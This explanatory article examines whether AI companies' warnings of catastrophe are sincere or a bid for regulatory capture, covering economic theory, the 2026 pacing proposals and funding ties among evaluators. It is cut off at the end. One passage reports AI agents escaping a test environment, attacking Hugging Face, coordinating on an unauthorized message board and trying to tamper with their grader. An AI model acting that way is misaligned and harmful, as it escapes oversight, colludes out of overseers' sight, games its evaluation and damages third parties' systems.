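# Are warnings about AI catastrophe sincere? The dispute over motives and its effect on alliances to restrict AI

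## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Some of the people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe also run the companies that build it. Critics have doubted their motives for years, and the dispute became a public argument in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked the whole industry to slow the rate at which its models gain capability. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Two weeks later the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), asked what the companies had to gain. Several of the analysts and former officials it interviewed thought the companies were courting voters and investors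 and hoping to set the terms of their own oversight.

All four companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Their leaders' gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics usually respond by accusing the companies of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), called this the most popular of the cynical explanations, all of which he thinks are false. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

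A government that dismisses an honest and accurate warning as salesmanship leaves its citizens in danger, but acting on a warning that is only salesmanship may shield a few rich firms from competition.

### Three questions

People who ask whether the warnings are sincere tend to mix up three separate questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and who benefits if somebody acts on it. Most of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

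Take belief and truth first. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology and, as Alexander recounts, has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. LeCun says he isn't worried. Both men can be perfectly honest, and at least one of them still has the odds badly wrong. (LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so in this pair the commercial interest sits with the man who is calm.)

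A warning that serves the speaker's interests can still be true. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Amodei made this incident one of the two main grounds for his essay. He had an obvious commercial reason to dwell on it, since it had happened to his chief rival, though he added that milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic too.

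Another possible motive is profit, though the person giving the warning may not be the one who benefits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned four days before the essay appeared and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that this was not a marketing stunt, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. But the Associated Press reported that the two companies used his post to present themselves as the careful leaders of the market when they needed new capital, so his warning may have helped his former employer.

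Some critics raise objections that do not depend on whether the warnings are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf was willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting Amodei set the pace of development. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

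The second question also has several parts, because "the warning" covers several different warnings. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The most immediate danger Amodei described is much smaller. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster but not an existential risk, so someone could accept one forecast and reject the other.

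### Who gives the warnings

Company heads get most of the attention and have the most money at stake, but their positions differ. Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing when Amodei published. On the same day, Altman said that a listing for OpenAI in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the worries about safety, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year*. It is also unclear which company a general slowdown would help, since it might preserve a leader's advantage or give the others time to catch up.

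Their staff form a second group. In July 2026, two months before the essay, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually carried 1,171 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not say when those tools should be used. The signatories include Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Nearly half of the signatories in late July worked at Anthropic. Staff who own shares in their employer gain from its success much as its founders do, so a signature from someone who stays is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. Coxon was one of several employees who resigned. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic at about the same time, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting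 in safety", as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*.

Charities sell no models, but they depend on donations, and donors give more readily to a cause that looks urgent. Some charities and funders also have personal ties to the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative, in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, objected that part of METR's funding comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Other charities are among the companies' harshest critics. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over fears like Coxon's and now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution was a way to "dissipate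 and redirect" the political will that had built up. Kokotajlo fears the same catastrophe the companies describe but still suspects their motives, so the dispute is not simply between believers and sceptics.

Academics without a company post have the smallest stake. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, came from a university career when he began campaigning in 2023. Hinton has belonged to this group only since he left Google. Professors have reputations and research grants to think about, but a slowdown in frontier AI development would not make them rich.

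Finally, politicians want votes, and AI had become an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, replied to Amodei that easing off was not enough when you are racing towards a cliff. He wanted a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant an AI mind smarter than any human and beyond human control. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, sided with Amodei and called on governments to step in. The Tribune, which printed both replies in *Direction is correct*, noted that Sunak is also an adviser to Anthropic.

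### From Turing to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Fear of AI catastrophe predates the AI industry. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect them to take control. His wartime colleague I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Neither man had an AI company to promote. Amodei didn't have one either in October 2013, when he debated the dangers of superintelligence with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. According to Alexander, Amodei did not work in technology at the time.

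Two open letters brought the subject to a wide public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter said the aim was not to halt AI development in general, only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. Bengio signed, and so did Musk, who had incorporated xAI two weeks earlier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. The letter divided people who were already critical of the industry.

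On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another charity, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did sign this one, alongside Hinton and Bengio. But unlike the March letter, which would have obliged their companies to stop some of their work, the May statement required nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence of how far they would go to reduce the risk.

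Between the two letters, on 16 May, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could, for example, copy itself and escape. Critics of the industry have cited the testimony ever since as a case of the leading company's head asking the state to decide who could compete with it. In the same hearing, Altman said he did not want to hold back smaller firms, researchers or open-source developers. He meant the licensing only for models above a threshold, though it was hard to say where a legislature should set that threshold, and it still is.

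Under President Donald Trump, the suspicion became a position held inside the White House. In October 2025 the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, after Jack Clark, one of its founders, had published an essay about his own fears. The company's leaders continued their warnings. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June both Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that the whole industry might slow down together under an international arrangement, though Anthropic added the condition that no competitor use the pause to get ahead. That same month both companies announced that they had filed preliminary papers for stock-market listings, a coincidence that Daily Sabah noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition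 heats up*.

### What Amodei proposed in September

In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone and could not act coherently in the world, so a laboratory would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He believed recursive self-improvement had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He argued that because models now misbehave in ways researchers can study, an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

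His remedy was pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. He set it out in three steps.

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei's precedent was the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once. It would choose and hire the evaluators, and they could publish their findings without its editorial control, according to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026).
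2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law stands in the way, since a pact among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026) explained in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thought regulation of all American frontier developers would work best, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.
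3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Alongside the third step, Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over China by withholding advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, as NDTV reported in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Rival companies would be unlikely to sign up without such an assurance, but a reader who suspects a cartel would expect the same promise.

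The endorsements were warm but mostly short on specifics. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without saying about what; Infobae noted that a few days earlier he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own July plan, in which an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He did not offer to open Google DeepMind to embedded evaluators. Within hours, four rivals had agreed that AI was moving too fast, and two of them had promised to let inspectors into their own companies, though neither promised that day to delay training a model.

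On 30 November Amodei published a second part to the essay, in which he still held that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project called the new essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research and development paused as soon as possible. He also wanted an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown during the pause.

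## The charge that warnings are meant to shut out competitors

Amodei has asked governments for rules that would bind his own company. His critics do not take this as evidence of good faith, because economists have long known that a firm can profit from regulation that costs it money.

### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they operate under and shape it to their own benefit. He began with American oil import quotas, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. Stigler reasoned that refiners hadn't sought the cash because they would have had to share it with every new firm it drew into refining, whereas quotas kept the gains among existing firms. He concluded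 that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

Most of his examples were of regulators keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In Texas and Louisiana, where the railways helped write the rules, trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, half the limit for trucks that served one station.

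Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. If he was right, an exemption for small developers in an AI bill doesn't prove that the bill's backers are disinterested, since self-interested backers might also need the exemption to get the bill passed.

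Later economists kept Stigler's insight but narrowed his claim. A writer in ProMarket (2021) conceded that industries have opposed too many new regulations for his theory to explain how regulation usually begins. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, pointed out that even rules that do good on balance can reduce the number of competitors, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close or sell. Such effects can occur without anyone intending them, so their presence is little evidence of why people asked for a law.

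Stigler explained why an industry might want barriers around it, but not why one firm would support a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, supplied the missing step. They imagined a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. The firm sells *x* units at price *p* and average cost *AC*, so its profit is (*p* − *AC*)*x*. A new rule adds Δ*AC* to its average cost. The rule also burdens the small firms, which cut their output, and the market price rises by Δ*p*. If the dominant firm goes on selling the same quantity, its profit changes by

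(Δ*p* − Δ*AC*)*x*,

which is a gain whenever the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Say the rule costs the dominant firm $1 a unit and pushes the price up by $3. It then complains about the $1, perhaps quite sincerely, and earns $2 more on everything it sells.

This is a cheaper way to hurt a rival than a price war, in which the larger firm loses money faster than its victim. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it. (Not everyone was persuaded. A critique that the Cato Institute published in 1990 called such theories no more valid than the largely abandoned ones about predatory pricing.)

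Much of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, tests and audits however little it sells. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. A $10 million audit would use up about 0.015% of that, but all the revenue of a start-up that sells $10 million a year. The main effect of such costs is to drive some firms out of the market and keep others from entering.

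But the mechanism fails if customers can easily go elsewhere. When demand is perfectly elastic, any price rise sends all the buyers away, so the dominant firm cannot raise its price and the rule only costs it money. Buyers of AI can switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Chinese open-weight models cost as little as one-thirtieth as much as American models, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A frontier developer that hoped to profit from regulation would therefore need the rules to restrain open-weight models too, and its critics have said from the beginning that this is the real aim.

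### Start-ups and open-weight models

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge famous in June 2023, three weeks after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that "Baptists", who want a restriction on principle, often end up allied with "bootleggers", who profit from it. He argued that the Baptists of AI sincerely believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open source.

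Andreessen granted that the Baptists might be sincere and even right, but thought that the bootleggers would use them as cover anyway. He cited Dodd-Frank as proof, because reformers wanted it to tame the banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks are now much larger. A few lines earlier he had gone further, writing that anyone paid a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger too. That would include most university researchers who study the risks. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links for this claim and found a Stanford project on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

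In a podcast a month later, Andreessen said that big companies wanted a market in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers", and that they were lobbying against open source as well as start-ups. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported that his firm declined to say which companies he meant. He wanted large and small firms to be free to build as fast as they could, with no barriers to open source and no protection for anybody. He later said that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because the field would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the state. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived this story after Amodei's September essay. The story rests on Andreessen's recollection, part of which he said was a paraphrase.

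In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting to capture the regulation of the industry. He thought it would be a catastrophe if they succeeded, because a handful of companies would then control AI, and with it much of what people read and learn. He saw open-weight models as a safeguard against that. LeCun also thinks the predictions of extinction are wrong, but his argument about concentrated power would carry some weight even if they were right, and someone who accepted both would have to compare the two dangers.

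Andrew Ng, an AI teacher and investor who co-founded the Google Brain research team, gave a fuller list of motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in the newsletter The Batch in 2024. He wrote that companies that train large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models. He also wrote that some people stood to sell compliance services to firms regulated by new laws, and gave as an example a prominent backer of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill. Ng also described how someone might become an alarmist without planning to. A mild warning brings attention and praise, the next warning is stronger, and eventually the speaker feels bound to stay consistent with earlier statements.

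### Sacks against Anthropic

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Amodei habitually turned what could be a legitimate concern into the most sensational version of it. Sacks accepted that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were reasonable worries, but he saw no evidence for so much alarm and suspected an agenda, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts.

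On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). California had just enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported the law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, whose essay had provoked Sacks, answered that simple rules with thresholds would protect start-ups.

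Sacks's charge doesn't easily explain why Anthropic was isolated in supporting SB 53. If the law sheltered incumbents, Google and Meta should have wanted it too, since they could afford to comply more easily than Anthropic. Sacks might reply that the law benefits whichever company already does what it requires. Salop and Scheffman's condition allows for this, because it compares a rule's effect on one firm's costs with its effect on rivals' costs. But then the charge is about Anthropic's advantage over other giants, and the harm to start-ups becomes a side effect.

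By August 2026 the argument had moved to federal testing of models before release. Amodei and Hassabis favoured a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks called the self-regulation a fig leaf for a government agency and the whole scheme a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. He also made an objection that has little to do with start-ups, writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, thought Sacks made too much of the comparison. San Francisco restaurants have to follow plenty of rules, which big chains probably find easier to follow,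 yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones.

Sacks had left the adviser's post and was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology when *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared. His response the next day is the best version of his case because it offered a test. "Go ahead," he told Amodei and Altman. He said they had a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frightened them they could slow down without an antitrust waiver, a regulator or outside evaluators policing companies that were nowhere near it. He thought slowing down also made commercial sense, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous liability and customers prefer software that behaves predictably. If they would slow down only in return for their favourite regulations,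 he would conclude that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) printed the post.

It is a fair challenge to anyone who says that a product may wreck the internet within a year. It is less fair as a test of motive, because a company that sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to slow down alone if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. Sacks's reply is that the two leaders are far enough ahead for this not to matter. If so, though, they also have less to gain from shutting out the firms behind them. Erick Erickson disagreed with him about the facts. In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he put Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones and expected them to catch up unless Washington intervened. (Erickson disclosed that Claude,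 Anthropic's own model, had written nearly all of the column.)

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress for binding rules. Sacks had said in September that slowing down would earn the companies goodwill, but he gave Anthropic none for this delay and wrote that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". As new evidence, he cited a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the definition would also cover companies using far less computing power than those Amodei said he had in mind.

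### The cartel argument

Conservative writers built on Sacks's accusation in the second half of 2026. In July, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller described Amodei's proposals as a moat with three parts: limits on open-source models, compliance rules too complex for a ten-person start-up, and controls on chip exports. He offered no evidence about Amodei's intentions and said only that some scepticism was fair. The third part fits badly with the other two, because Miller also argued that export controls had spurred China to build a ferocious competitor to the American chip industry.

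After the September essay, critics came to favour the word "cartel". The American Conservative made the most developed version of the charge in October. It argued that frontier developers lose huge sums because each must keep spending on new models or fall behind, and that an agreement to slow down would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken by a more aggressive competitor. Because cartel members tend to cheat, the magazine compared Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published rates that nineteenth-century railways lobbied for, which let each line see whether the others were secretly undercutting it. In this account, an understanding with China would then remove the threat from cheap foreign models.

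This is a better economic argument than the one about compliance costs, because it explains why companies that are already far ahead might want a pact. It also predicts much of what Amodei asked for, including inspection, an antitrust waiver and a deal with Beijing. But a sincere plan to slow a dangerous race would need the same things, because a developer will not hold back unless it can check that the others are holding back too, whether it wants to save money or prevent a disaster. Whether the companies accept terms that hurt them would distinguish the two motives. Erickson complained that Amodei's essay omitted one such term, product liability. He argued that an audit costs a large company little, but liability grows with the harm its products do.

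### Money, marriage and the evaluators

The critics also target the people who would do the inspecting. Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation that could supply embedded evaluators, and Sacks replied that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) extended this into a theory of the whole movement in a 14 September post that drew nearly 5 million views. He called the movement a "regulatory capture machine". In his account, a foundation grows rich on Anthropic shares and pays for both METR and journalism about AI doom. The journalism creates demand for evaluators and excitement about the models, the shares rise, and the cycle repeats.

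Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, does have a family tie to Anthropic, and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic confirmed to *Fortune* that he joined its technical staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The connections are older than Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it stated on its website that Karnofsky was living in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers at the time. Christiano later founded the research centre where METR began as a team.

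The claim that Open Philanthropy pays for METR is much weaker. METR's published list of donors does not include Open Philanthropy, under that name or its current one, Coefficient Giving. Nor does it include Coefficient's main backer, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But the list includes pooled funds and ends with "many others", so it does not rule out indirect funding.

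A different route from Anthropic's investors to METR is easier to document. Erickson's column had Moskovitz leading Anthropic's first funding round, but the company's announcement in 2021 named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, with Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the others. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. So two early investors in Anthropic do stand behind donors to METR. (Hot Air added that Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, led another of Anthropic's rounds. He did, in 2022, but the administrators of his bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024.)

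Bass was right that a foundation's wealth rises with Anthropic's value. Moskovitz confirmed this when he said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in "our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion is less certain. *Forbes* had estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion, so Bass seems to have treated the upper limit as the actual holding. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the latest tax filing by Good Ventures lumps private investments together without naming Anthropic, so it can't be used to check the figure. The link to journalism is better supported. Coefficient's records list $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most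 of its funding as of 2025 but says donors have no control over its reporting.

Bass exaggerated when he wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. The word "payroll" would better fit the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has since hired as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

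METR has also admitted in a report that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from the laboratories. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted the admission and argued that an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He added that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR also employs former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

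None of this shows that the people involved invented a danger to make money. Their friendships and grants go back to a time when few others took the subject seriously, and people who share an unusual fear are likely to work together, fund one another and sometimes marry. But an evaluator can be sincere and still too close to the company it inspects. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), found that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagined an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company halfway through an inspection and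 knows that the company may not invite them back after a harsh report. He considers predictions of human extinction "crank" claims, but somebody who believed them would have even more reason to want the gaps in the rules closed.

### What the accusers own

The people who make the charge also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and six months after his essay it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. He also invested early in Facebook and sat on the board of its parent company, Meta, then the leading American publisher of such models. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its three rivals. Rules that burdened open-weight models would have cost both men's companies money.

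Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. In July 2025, while he was advising Trump, Craft put $22 million into Vultron, an AI start-up that makes tools for government contractors, and the announcement mentioned his White House role. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year that a special government employee may work. Sacks says that he and Craft have sold most of their stakes in AI and cryptocurrency. That November *The New York Times* counted 449 remaining holdings in companies with some tie to AI, and Sacks rejected its account of a conflict of interest.

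In their 2024 manifesto *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz openly presented their firm as the champion of start-ups against large companies and bad regulation. Their defence, in effect, is that open competition benefits both investors in start-ups and the public. That is plausible for prices, but it doesn't address the possibility that a start-up builds something dangerous.

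Ng gave a more modest answer. He said he strongly favoured open source and admitted that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He preferred to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open source, than about why someone supports it.

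## The charge that warnings are advertising and a distraction

Andreessen, Sacks and their allies think that frontier developers want too much regulation, while another group of critics accuses the same companies of wanting too little. Many in this second group study discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, and they think talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products and escape rules about harms that are already happening.

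Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's team on AI ethics until 2020, is one of the best-known critics to make this charge. At a conference in June 2023 she called the story of AI as an existential threat a diversion, spread by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She also doubted the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The same month, the editors of *Nature* compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quoted these lines in *Big bang, low bar* to attack them.

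A warning can distract people whether or not the speaker intends it to, so these critics don't need to show that anyone is lying. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that well-meaning academics and charities may accidentally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk.

### Danger as an advertisement

An executive who warns that a product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors that it is immensely powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made this point about *The Adolescence of Technology*, the long essay Amodei published in January 2026, calling it a pitch deck as well as a warning. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

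The timing proves little, because companies usually need longer than seventeen days to arrange a deal of that size, and some of the investors had probably decided to invest before the essay appeared. The magazine also complained that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, were too modest for someone who believed civilisation might be in danger within a year or two. He had not yet called for a slowdown at the time.

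In April 2026 the accusation came from inside the industry. Anthropic had announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. Only 11 organisations got access, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Amodei then repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called this "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, Altman compared Anthropic on a podcast to a firm that builds a bomb, announces it is about to drop it, and offers a $100 million shelter to the customers it chooses. He granted that some safety worries were legitimate, but thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people who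 consider themselves trustworthy.

Altman was talking about a competitor, and in the same interview he partly blamed Anthropic for a recent attack on his home. He had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. So the remark is decent evidence that people who sell AI regard fear as a sales tool, but weak evidence of what Anthropic intended. In August he faulted the whole industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses instead of explaining AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). The next month he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

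The advertising charge fits some warnings much better than others. A bank that hears that Mythos can find holes in its software has a reason to want Mythos before someone uses a similar model against it, so this kind of warning is close to a product demonstration. A warning that makers may lose control of their models is a poor way to sell them, because the bank wants software that follows instructions. Such a warning might still attract an investor who believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will earn the most, or an engineer who wants to do important work. Bristow and colleagues list publicity, investment and recruitment among the benefits to companies.

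Investors and the public may well react to the warnings in opposite ways. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* says the message works for fundraising but frightens consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told a gathering of communications specialists that the warnings were partly fundraising and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy, said some executives believe the concern is genuine. These are opinions from people who know the business but have not measured any of this.

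The harm that warnings do to AI companies is easier to see. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Opponents of data centres blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, though people also object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, so the warnings can't explain all of this opposition. A firm that used fear purely as advertising would have had good reason to change its message by then, unless it sold mainly to other businesses and cared little about public opinion.

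Nobody can know how much money Anthropic would have raised in 2026 if Amodei had not warned about AI. Its models were improving and its revenue was growing quickly, which would have attracted investors anyway. Investors have also backed LeCun, who thinks the fears are misplaced. The case that warnings raise sales or investment therefore rests on timing and on the opinions of people in the trade.

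### Attention and the harms of today

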